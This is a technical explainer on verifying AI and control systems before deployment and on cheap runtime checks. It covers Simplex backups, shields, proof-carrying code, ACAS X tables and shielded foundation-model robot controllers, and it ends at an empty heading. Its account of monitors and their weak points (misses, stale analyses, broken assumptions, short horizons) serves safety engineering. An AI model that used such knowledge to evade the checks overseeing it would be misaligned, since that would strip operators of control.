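# Offline verification and cheap runtime safety checks for deployed AI

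## What is worked out before deployment and what is left for runtime

Offline verification for deployed AI means doing the slow part of a safety analysis before a system goes into use, leaving only a fast test to run when the system acts. Engineers have long worked this way on aircraft, industrial plants and robots. Developers now do something similar with language models and with software agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer. The slow part can be a mathematical proof, an exhaustive search, simulations, labelling examples, or red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. The runtime test may be a table lookup, a single inequality or a small classifier.

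Verifying that a controller is safe can take much longer than the time between its decisions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) simulates a satellite that must stay inside a safe region as it approaches another satellite. Its controller issues a thrust command every 0.1 seconds. The evidence for safety is a small neural network that assigns a number to every combination of position and velocity. If those numbers meet certain conditions everywhere, the satellite can never leave the safe region. Checking the conditions everywhere took 50 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers, enough time for the controller to make about 2,500 decisions. For eight layers of sixteen neurons, the verification tool had no answer after two hours. Engineers therefore have to complete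 the proof before deployment or find something smaller to prove.

### The vocabulary and the form of a guarantee

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains what such an analysis delivers with the example of a car driving straight at a wall. The same example can illustrate the main terms. The *specification* states precisely what counts as unsafe, which here is touching the wall. The *environment model* describes how the world responds to actions. Here we assume that the car can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. The *offline analysis*, done before deployment, shows that a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop. The *runtime check*, which the car's computer applies throughout the drive, is whether v² ≤ 2d, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. Just before the check would fail, the computer switches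 to the *fallback*, a safe response that the designers chose in advance. For the car this is full braking, while in other systems it might be refusing a request or asking a person.

The states that pass form the *certified set*. The analysis proves that the car can stay safe from any state in this set. The set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the specification right now. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour satisfies the specification because it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

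A check can go wrong by blocking something safe (a *false alarm*) or by letting something unsafe through (a *miss*). A separate measure, *coverage*, is the share of situations in deployment for which the offline analysis supports a verdict. For example, the stopping-distance formula covers a straight approach to a fixed wall but not a cyclist crossing the road. The inequality still returns a pass or a fail for the cyclist, but the analysis doesn't support that result.

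Guarantees in this field all have the same conditional form:

If assumptions A hold and the check passes, then property P holds.

A car 50 metres from the wall and moving at 9 metres per second passes the check, since 81 is less than 100, and the model puts its stopping distance at 40.5 metres. If ice on the road halves the braking, the car needs 81 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the algebra is correct and the check ran as designed. The guarantee of P applies only when A is true, and on the ice A is false.

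The theorem behind the satellite monitor of Henzinger and colleagues has the same form. Their monitor predicts the region that the satellite could reach in the near future and verifies the safety network only there. The theorem assumes that the predicted region contains every state the satellite can reach in that time, that the local verifier is correct, and that each round of computation finishes within one observation interval. If these assumptions hold and the monitor reports no violation, the network's safety conditions hold along the satellite's path up to the chosen horizon. The measured average was below 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available. This supports the timing assumption but doesn't prove it, because the theorem requires every round to finish in time, and the computation grows when the satellite flies close to the edge of the certified region.

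Engineers can make A easier to satisfy by building uncertainty into the environment model, for instance by allowing any braking strength between 0.5 and 1. However, this shrinks the certified set and so causes more false alarms on dry roads.

### A verified backup: the Simplex architecture

Braking is an obvious fallback for a car, but a fallback for an aircraft or a chemical plant has to be designed. The Simplex architecture is a long-standing way to do this. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade control software while the plant keeps running. A sophisticated controller that nobody has been able to verify runs the plant most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a switching rule detects danger. They demonstrated it with a computer balancing an inverted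 pendulum, and invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran. These changes could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program tries to sort the list first. It can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter them. A single pass then checks that the result is in order, and a timer checks that the program finishes on time. If either check fails, the system uses a slow, verified bubble sort instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

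Control is harder to check than sorting, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha points out that it is enough to know that the command leads to a state the backup controller can still handle. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

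*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a switching rule that engineers prepare offline. They first identify the recoverable states, a set that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. They then shrink this set by a safety margin, which depends on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts. At runtime, the backup takes over as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. Without the margin, the system could leave the recoverable set between one check and the next.

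Engineers can choose how much of this to finish before deployment. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a region computed in advance from a look-ahead at runtime, in which the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks whether it ends somewhere safe. A precomputed region takes little computation to consult, but computing it can become intractable for systems with many variables, and the methods that do work tend to leave out many safe states. The look-ahead is easier to adapt to a changing environment because an engineer only has to update the simulation, but its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with runtime checks, which allows the use of controllers that are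 hard to verify beforehand, including neural networks.

Henzinger and colleagues argue most forcefully for runtime work. They say a satellite visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so a proof about every state is mostly wasted effort. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional state space has a trillion points to check, against about 100 along a single path. But runtime checks find problems only in flight. For the network on which the two-hour verification had failed, their monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. They acknowledge that a warning can also come too late for the fallback to work. Offline verification, where feasible, exposes a bad network before launch.

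### What a decision costs

Whether offline work saves computation depends on how many times someone uses the result. The cost per decision is

F/N + c + p·e

where F is the cost of the offline analysis, N the number of decisions before someone has to redo it, c the cost of the cheap check, p the share of cases that the cheap check passes on to something more expensive, and e the cost of each such escalation. Spreading F over N decisions is *amortization*. A cheap check on everything, with an expensive one behind it for doubtful cases, is a *cascade*.

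Suppose a full safety check takes 50 milliseconds, and a quick one takes 1 millisecond but sends 5 percent of cases on to the full check. The runtime part then takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 milliseconds, which saves 46.5 milliseconds per decision. If the offline analysis behind the quick check took 10 CPU-hours, or 36 million milliseconds, it breaks even after about 774,000 decisions (36 million / 46.5), or 21.5 hours at ten decisions per second.

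If the developers have to redo the analysis every day, it saves little time, averaging about 45 milliseconds per decision against 50 for running the full check every time. The average falls to about 9.5 milliseconds if they redo it weekly, but rises to 87 if they redo it every twelve hours, which is slower than always running the full check. If half of all cases were doubtful and had to be escalated, instead of one in twenty, the analysis would have to stay valid for 1.5 million decisions, or nearly 42 hours, to break even.

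Whether an offline analysis must be repeated after an update depends on which part of the system it covered. Hobbs and colleagues count it as an advantage of backup designs that nobody has to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. An analysis of the main controller itself loses accuracy from the next update if the check isn't changed too, a problem called *staleness*.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents a way to run programs from untrusted sources inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a stray memory access can crash the machine. Under this method, called proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever writes a program must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it. When the kernel receives the program, it derives a logical formula from the code that is true only if every memory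 access is legal, then checks that the attached proof proves the formula. A program altered by an attacker either fails this check or still obeys the policy. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The paper's proofs took 5 to 10 seconds to generate automatically and 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, with a checker of about five pages of C code.

After that single check the program runs with no safety tests, so c and p are both zero. The trial programs were packet filters, short routines that examine each incoming network packet to determine whether an application should receive it. For one of the four filters, the time spent checking the proof was recovered after 1,200 packets when compared with the standard interpreter, which tests memory accesses as it runs. It took 10,500 packets compared with a filter in a safe programming language, and 28,000 compared with machine code containing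 inserted memory checks. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, 28,000 packets take 28 seconds to arrive.

Those figures leave out the 5 to 10 seconds the code's author spends generating the proof. Including that time for a single machine moves break-even against the interpreter from about a second to between one and two hours, and against the inserted checks to between one and two days. But the author generates the proof only once, and any number of machines can use it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives as a main attraction that verification happens offline and only once, however many times the program runs.

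Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the escalation term. They trained policies (neural networks that choose actions) to steer an agent around obstacles, and guarded them with a shield, a component that permits only actions the analysis finds safe. Consulting the shield at every step made the computation 31 to 40 times slower. So they spent 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy proving in which regions of the input space the policy is safe without the shield, and consulted the shield only outside those regions. The shield was then active 29 to 45 percent of the time, and the computation was 13 to 22 times slower than with no shield. The analysis left about 60,000 separate unsafe regions, and searching them at every step could have cancelled the time saved. They therefore merged neighbouring regions into larger ones, although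 this meant the shield would sometimes run when it wasn't needed.

The formula includes only the time taken to reach a decision, not the harm from misses or the work lost to false alarms. When cases are escalated to a person, p has to be very small. If a reviewer needs two minutes per case, escalating one case in a thousand adds 120 milliseconds to the average time per case, more than twice what it would take to run the full check on every case in the example.

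### Deadlines

When an answer has to arrive by a fixed time, the worst-case computation time matters more than the average. The scheduling theory that Sha and colleagues built into Simplex describes each repeating task by its period and its worst-case computation time. It guarantees that tasks meet their deadlines only while total processor use, calculated from those worst cases, stays under a threshold. A check that nearly always takes 1 millisecond but occasionally takes 300 is therefore unsuitable for a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds.

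Offline work can be worthwhile even when it saves no computation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spacecraft docks once, making ten decisions per second for 20 minutes, or 12,000 in all. Analysing each decision during docking would take 2 seconds, for a total of 6.7 hours of computing. Preparing a lookup table beforehand would take 10 hours. The table takes more computing, but it is the only usable option because the spacecraft needs a decision every 0.1 seconds. Offline work can also run on machines that the vehicle could not carry. Corsi and colleagues did their verification on a cluster with 160 processors and measured the runtime overhead on a laptop.

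A cascade must also meet the deadline. If the slow check cannot finish within the period, doubtful cases must go to the fallback first and to that check afterwards.

### Proofs, tables and classifiers

The offline phase produces a proof, a table of solved cases, or a classifier fitted to examples. The stopping-distance inequality comes from a proof that covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, so the computer only has to evaluate the inequality at runtime.

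A table lists the cases one by one. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example for the traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. One emergency signal and two lights make eight combinations. Four of them break a rule, and the table gives a legal replacement for each. Anyone can inspect all eight rows, but tables grow quickly. This one is already inadequate if a further rule requires both lights to be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other, because the right output then depends on what the lights showed before.

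Training fits a classifier to labelled examples, and the evidence for its reliability is an error rate on other examples. Only a proof or a complete table can give a guarantee over all the cases in the model. Corsi and colleagues illustrate the difference with policies instead of classifiers. Their five best policies for one task went through 100 random trials without a collision, but formal verification then found inputs for each one on which it behaves unsafely. The two results are consistent, because a clean record in 100 independent trials is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

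The difference between a proof and a classifier lies in the evidence behind it and has little to do with file format. The satellite's safety network is also trained, but it counts as a proof once a verifier has confirmed its conditions for every state. Classifiers are used because for many questions there is no alternative. Nobody can write down exactly which requests to a language model are harmful, and without a specification there is nothing to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that formal verification scales badly to large models even when there is a specification.

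These methods come from several research communities. Simplex came out of industrial control in the mid-1990s, and proof-carrying code came out of programming-language research at about the same time. In 2004 control theorists added the barrier certificate. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* defines it as a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every path the system can take. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, used such functions to decide when a backup controller should take over. Bloem and colleagues contributed shield synthesis, which automatically builds a correcting component from a few critical rules. Zheng and colleagues now propose applying the older ideas to systems that contain large AI models. In their proposal, the AI model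 replaces the unverified controller in a Simplex design, and AI-written code or specifications come with evidence that a small, trusted program can check. They warn that some properties engineers can prove at design time are too slow to test during operation, and that others depend on information the running system does not have.

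## Shields: tables of permitted actions computed in advance

The traffic-light table in *Shield Synthesis* has only eight rows because its rules concern a single moment. Robots and aircraft are harder to shield because an action that is harmless now can lead to an accident several steps later, and the outcome may depend partly on chance. Before deployment, engineers can calculate how likely each action in each state is to end in an accident and store the results. At runtime, the shield looks up the current state and permits only the actions whose stored risk is low enough.

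### From a model to a table

The calculation starts from a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot collects parcels near the top of a staircase. It can be Far from the stairs, Near them, at the Edge, or Fallen. In the first three states it can advance or retreat. The floor is slippery, so the robot sometimes ends up closer to the stairs than intended. The specification is that the robot is never Fallen.

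For every state s, let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of a fall within k steps that any choice of actions can achieve. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 for Fallen and 0 for the other states. Each further step uses the result of the one before:

Rₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Vₖ(s) = the smallest Rₖ(s, a) over all actions a

The sum runs over all next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and Vₖ(Fallen) is always 1. Rₖ(s, a) is therefore the risk of taking action a now and the safest available actions afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition in TempestPy, a program that builds shields automatically. With invented probabilities, the robot's risks are:

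| State | Action | Next state | Risk within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | advance | Near 0.9, Edge 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| Far | retreat | Far 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | advance | Edge 0.8, Fallen 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Near | retreat | Far 0.9, Edge 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edge | advance | Fallen 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge | retreat | Near 0.8, Fallen 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.216 |

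The 0.038 in the first row is the risk of advancing from Far. This action takes the robot to Near with probability 0.9 and to the Edge with probability 0.1. The smallest two-step risks in those states are 0.02 and 0.2, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038.

The designers now choose a risk threshold, say 0.05 over three steps. Both actions pass in Far, but only retreating passes in Near. Neither passes at the Edge, where even a retreat has a risk of 0.216. Pranger and Könighofer call such states dangerous, and their shield permits the action with the lowest risk. The finished shield has three rows: advance or retreat in Far, retreat in Near, and retreat at the Edge.

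At runtime, a short function converts the sensor readings into one of the model's states, and the shield looks up the matching row. TempestPy stores the risks themselves, so a user can change the threshold without repeating the analysis.

The computed risk depends on how many steps ahead the analysis looks. Over one step, advancing from Far appears to carry no risk, although it takes the robot to the Edge one time in ten. Over longer horizons the risk levels off at about 0.041, so in this small example a three-step analysis gives the same permitted actions as an unlimited one.

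A threshold of 5 percent applies to each decision separately, not to the robot's whole working life. Every trip from Far towards the stairs carries a risk of about 4.1 percent, even though the shield makes the robot retreat straight afterwards. After 20 trips, the chance of at least one fall is about 57 percent. A system that runs for years needs a much smaller threshold. A threshold of zero would remove the risk in the model, but this robot would then never leave Far and never collect a parcel.

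Sometimes nobody can put probabilities on what happens next, for instance when another agent's intentions are unknown. The model then becomes a game. Where the other agent moves, the recursion takes the highest risk over its possible moves instead of an average. TempestPy can compute this version too. The result holds however the other agent behaves within the model, so the shield is stricter.

### Restricting a choice or replacing it

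A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* replaces the controller's choice if the risk is too high. In the staircase example, a pre-shield would offer a robot in the Near state only "retreat", while a post-shield would let the robot choose "advance" and then change it to "retreat".

A post-shield works with any controller because the controller needs no information about the shield, whereas a pre-shield needs a controller that can choose from a restricted set of actions. The designer of a post-shield must also decide which action replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the controller rates highest.

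The choice has a large effect on performance if the controller learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the two terms to refer to timing. Its pre-shield is active while the controller learns, and its post-shield is added only afterwards. In one test, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The average score, where lower is better, was 11,371 with a post-shield that picked at random among the safe actions and 6,912 with a pre-shield. The controller trained without a shield had learned actions that the post-shield then had to override. Choosing the replacement actions to lower the score improved it by only 5 percent, and the shield intervened 29 percent more often.

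An agent trained with a shield can perform worse than one trained without it if the shield is later removed. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and loses by crashing. In 1,000 games played without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870, while an agent trained with one won 698, since it had never experienced the consequences of a dangerous move. Penalising the agent during training for every action the shield blocked raised its wins to between 741 and 776. With the shield on during play, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games. The researchers conclude that a shield used in training has to stay in place in deployment.

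### Why tables grow, and how to shrink them

Ten variables with ten values each make 10¹⁰ states, so with five actions per state the table has 5×10¹⁰ entries. At four bytes per entry, that is 200 gigabytes, and an eleventh variable would make it two terabytes. Storing one permitted-or-blocked bit per entry instead of a risk makes the table 32 times smaller, but adding three more variables would make it 1,000 times larger.

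The specification alone can enlarge a table. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in models whose states record only position. Checking a speed limit takes two consecutive positions, acceleration takes three and jerk takes four. The last position in each check is where the next action leads, so the shield must store the current position for speed, the latest two for acceleration and the latest three for jerk. On a road with 100 positions, there are 100, 10,000 and one million possible histories, respectively. The paper proves that some specifications cannot be enforced with a shorter memory.

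Many of those histories are irrelevant, because once a car has broken the speed limit, there is no need to analyze its acceleration. Cano and colleagues therefore solve the simplest limit first and discard every history that fails it before they consider the next. On a grid of about 470 by 120 positions, each stage discarded about 90 percent of the candidates, and the method cut computation time from 48 seconds to 19 and memory from 2.5 gigabytes to just under one. In a benchmark where the simpler limits ruled out nothing, the method took slightly longer than solving everything at once.

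Engineers usually shrink a table by *abstraction*, which means leaving out whatever has no bearing on safety. The staircase model, for example, omits the robot's battery and the contents of its parcels. If an abstraction groups states with different risks, engineers must treat every state in the group as the riskiest one to keep the shield safe, which causes false alarms. Another way to shrink a table is to analyse hazards one at a time. Könighofer and colleagues describe an earlier offline shield for a game with four opponents. Its designers computed the table for a single opponent and combined the results during play.

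Position and speed are continuous, so a table also needs a grid. Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and find the cells from which a controller can stay safe forever. They start with the set of cells that lie entirely within the specification, then remove every cell in which each action could lead outside the set, repeating this until no more cells can be removed. The shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell.

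The slowest step is working out which cells an action can lead to from anywhere inside a given cell. Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of doing this for a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in motion. Every 0.1 seconds the controller decides whether to hit the ball, and hitting only works when the ball is at least 4 metres up. On a fine grid of 3.6 million cells over height and velocity, a rigorous analysis, which computes a region certain to contain every possible outcome, took 41 hours. Simulating 16 starting points in each cell took 19 minutes.

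The simulation can miss an outcome that lies between its starting points, so the faster shield isn't proven safe. The researchers tested each shield for a million runs with a controller that acted at random. On a coarser grid with four starting points per cell, they found an unsafe run. With 16 points they found none, so they estimate with 99 percent confidence that at least 99.9999 percent of runs are safe. The rigorous method was too cautious on the coarser grid, where it couldn't show that any safe strategy existed, although the sampled shield worked there.

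### ACAS X: precomputed tables in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots and unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the task is difficult because the sensors are noisy and neither pilots nor aircraft respond the same way every time. The developers model encounters as a Markov decision process and solve it offline to produce a table that the aircraft carries.

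The recursion is similar to the one for a shield, but it minimises an expected penalty that counts needless alerts as well as collisions. Each entry holds the expected penalty for an advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest value. Because there is no threshold, there is no stated limit on the probability of a collision.

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, shows how large these tables can get. It describes an encounter by seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The horizontal table covers five advisories, which are to do nothing or to turn left or right at one of two rates. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original table took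 hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points wherever the values changed smoothly, but that still left 120 million points and 600 million numbers, or over 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers are often old, because certifying new ones is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues put the practical limit at about 120 megabytes.

An encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point in the table, so the system uses the nearest one. To allow for sensor noise, it considers several possible positions of the other aircraft, weights them by how likely they are, and picks the advisory with the best average score. If several aircraft are nearby, it looks up each one separately, then either adds the scores or uses only those for the most threatening aircraft.

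Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training gave poor results because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can swap them. They therefore put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the advisory. This raised the share of turning advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the original table on most measures of safety and efficiency, possibly because it smooths the jumps between grid points.

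*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement. It compares five of the 45 networks in a widely used set with the tables they were meant to replace. The networks matched 92 to 99 percent of entries where the table advises no manoeuvre, but only 57 to 70 percent of those where it advises a turn. An overall accuracy figure hides this gap, since most entries advise no manoeuvre. Because of the mismatches, anything engineers have proved about the table has to be proved again for the network, although the simulations by Julian and colleagues suggest that a mismatch doesn't necessarily cause a collision.

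Boniol and colleagues propose an exact alternative. Their version of ACAS Xu has five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each table covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 states, or nearly 90 million. They write each state as 30 bits and store the table as a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one bit at a time. Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part only once. Many branches can be merged this way because large areas of the table give the same advice.

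The order of the tests affects the diagram's size. For one table, a program searched for a better order and reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Neighbouring grid points are also numbered so that their codes differ in a single bit, which makes adjacent areas more likely to share a branch. The diagrams were then checked to confirm that they assign exactly one advisory to every state.

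The diagrams reproduce every advisory but omit the costs used to choose it. Julian and colleagues use those costs to average over uncertain positions and to account for several aircraft at once, so a system with only the diagrams would need another way to do both.

Compressing a table faithfully doesn't establish that its advice is safe. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts supercomputing centre MGHPCC, cites billions of simulated flight hours, but a simulation covers only the encounters that someone generates. Checking every possible case is infeasible. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 29,212,664 regions between grid points in the core table, which produce at least half a trillion cases.

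Researchers derived a formula for the *safe region* of each advisory, the relative positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory will avoid the other aircraft. To test an advisory, they only need to check whether the encounter lies inside that region, and can ignore how the table chose the advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the theorem for the simplest model. It states that no collision ever occurs if the encounter starts in the safe region of the current advisory, the system at each step either keeps that advisory or issues a new one that satisfies the formula, and the aircraft accelerates as advised.

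The theorem rests on assumptions, such as the pilot's reaction time, and on a simplified picture of an encounter. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original proof treated each aircraft as a flat cylinder and viewed the encounter from the side. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work with a proof assistant. The 2022 paper presents a method that automatically derives the explicit formula for the safe region. The 2021 work relaxed another assumption by treating an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

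### Computing the shield during operation

A table covers every state in the model, including those the system never visits. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, objected that such tables take a long time to compute, use a lot of memory, and delay a running system that has to search a huge database. Their alternative, *online shielding*, analyses only the states that the system could reach soon.

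It works because many systems don't have to make decisions all the time. A robot driving along a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next junction. While it drives, the computer builds a small Markov decision process that starts from the present situation and covers all the ways other agents might move in the meantime. It then computes the risk of each option at the junction. The results are ready when the robot arrives, and the computer can discard them afterwards.

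In the game of Snake, the junctions are the crossings of a maze. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each horizon. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, and looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. Longer snakes made little difference to the computation time, although they greatly increase the number of possible positions and therefore the size of a full table. Once the other snake chooses a corridor, the computer can repeat the analysis with one less uncertainty.

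With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent that kept its shield during play won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. The paper cites an offline shield for a similar game, with a horizon of 10 steps, that took about six hours (21,600 seconds) to compute on a notebook. If an online analysis takes one second, the table would have to be used for more than 21,600 decisions on the same map before it saved any computation. Online analysis has a further advantage in Snake because the computer would otherwise be idle while the snake moves.

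Online shielding has two limitations. First, an agent that follows the shield can still reach a position where every option is dangerous, if the danger lies beyond the shield's horizon. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between two neighbouring decision points. Second, they give no upper limit on the computation time, so the agent may reach a decision point before the analysis is finished. They consider the method suitable only where the agent can wait or do something else that is safe; an aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air to wait.

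They also use a threshold relative to the safest available action. An action passes if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the lowest risk of any available action. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action. However, the rule can allow a high risk in one state and block a much lower one in another. With δ = 0.05 in the staircase example, an action may be up to 20 times as risky as the safest one. In Near, where the safest action has a risk of 2 percent, the robot may therefore advance despite a 36 percent chance of a fall. In Far, it may not advance even though the risk is only 3.8 percent, because retreating has no risk. For their later experiments, Könighofer and colleagues used a fixed limit of 1 percent, with the safest action as the fallback.

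*Model predictive shielding* needs even less analysis. It applies the Simplex architecture's runtime look-ahead only to the action the main controller proposes, and permits that action if the backup policy could then reach a safe state within a set number of steps. If the car is 50 metres from a wall, moving at 9 metres per second, and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for one second, it will be 40.5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second and will need 50 metres to stop. The shield therefore rejects acceleration. If the car coasts for that second, it will have 41 metres left and need 40.5 to stop, so the shield permits coasting.

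When the test fails, the backup policy takes over, even if some other action would have been safe and more useful. A risk-based shield lets the controller choose any safe action. Pranger and Könighofer mention a newer variant, dynamic model predictive shielding, which replaces the fixed backup with a planner that is also designed to make progress on the task.

### Calling the shield only where the policy needs it

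If engineers can prove offline that a particular policy behaves safely in most situations, the shield only has to run in the others. Corsi and colleagues use this idea in verification-guided shielding, and the previous section used its overhead figures to illustrate escalation.

The method divides the space of possible inputs into boxes. A fast program called ε-ProVe samples points in each box. If the policy acts safely at every sampled point, the program marks the box as probably safe. Otherwise, it splits the box further or gives up on it. A slower program, Marabou, then tries to prove that each probably safe box contains no unsafe input. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe group. A clustering step then merges the unsafe boxes, and the shield runs only inside the merged ones.

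The first benchmark was the obstacle-avoidance task from the previous section, for which the researchers trained more than 250 policies. Formal analysis found none that was safe for every input. The sampling took four to eight minutes per policy, a small fraction of the time the proofs took, and building the shield took less than three seconds. When the shield ran at every step, it changed between 5 and 11 percent of the actions; the rest were already safe. Running it only in the unproven boxes saved 41 to 65 percent of the computation.

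In the second benchmark, a robot navigated without a map. The original shield added less computation here than in the first benchmark. Running the policy with it took 4.4 to 4.8 times as much computation as running the policy alone, and the new method reduced this to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. For one policy, the shield ran at only 1.3 percent of steps, which on its own should add about 5 percent to the computation, but the measured increase was 60 percent. Most of that increase probably comes from checking which box the input lies in.

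The researchers skipped the formal proofs in this second benchmark to save time. Sampling shows only that its boxes are safe with high probability. The savings in this benchmark therefore come with a weaker guarantee than those in the first.

Since 2024, robot developers have increasingly used foundation models, large networks trained on broad data that can follow spoken or written instructions. No existing tool can verify a network of that size. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the controller in two, in a design called FEARL. The foundation model condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, with only two layers of 32 units, uses this list and readings from simple sensors, such as laser distance measurements, to choose the action. Only this second network has to be verified.

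The analysis requires the small network to act safely for every possible list of numbers. If an obstacle is close ahead, the network must not issue a command to drive forward, whatever the foundation model outputs. A verdict therefore remains valid even if the foundation model misinterprets the scene completely.

FEARL was tested on three simulated tasks, one of them with two different foundation models. The analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and certified between 79 and 99 percent of the small network's input space. The controllers broke a safety rule in up to 2.7 percent of cases without a shield, and in none with a shield that operated only outside the certified part. The shield replaced at most 1.1 percent of actions, but this lowered one controller's success rate from 80 to 68 percent, so even a few interventions can noticeably reduce success if they come at the wrong moments.

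"Certified" is a weaker claim here than in the first benchmark of 2024. FEARL uses an extended form of the sampling program and doesn't follow it with a formal proof. The analysis is meant to give a 99.99 percent chance that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit all parts of that volume equally often, so the paper's bound on the violation rate multiplies the 0.5 percent by the certified share and by a factor for how concentrated the robot's visits are. If a robot spent all its time evenly spread over one hundredth of the input space, that factor would be 100. With 79 percent certified, the bound would then permit violations in up to 39 percent of steps. The actual rate could be far lower, as the simulations suggest, but the certificate wouldn't establish that.

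The researchers also tried a variant on a real wheeled robot, with settings that lowered the confidence to 97.6 percent. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 percent without it. It reached its goal in 61 percent of runs with or without the shield. Zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 percent, so the result supports the claim that the shield helps but can't show how safe the robot is. The method also covers only rules that simple sensors can check. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass down near the edge of a table, which can't be checked with distance measurements alone.

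### What the tools automate

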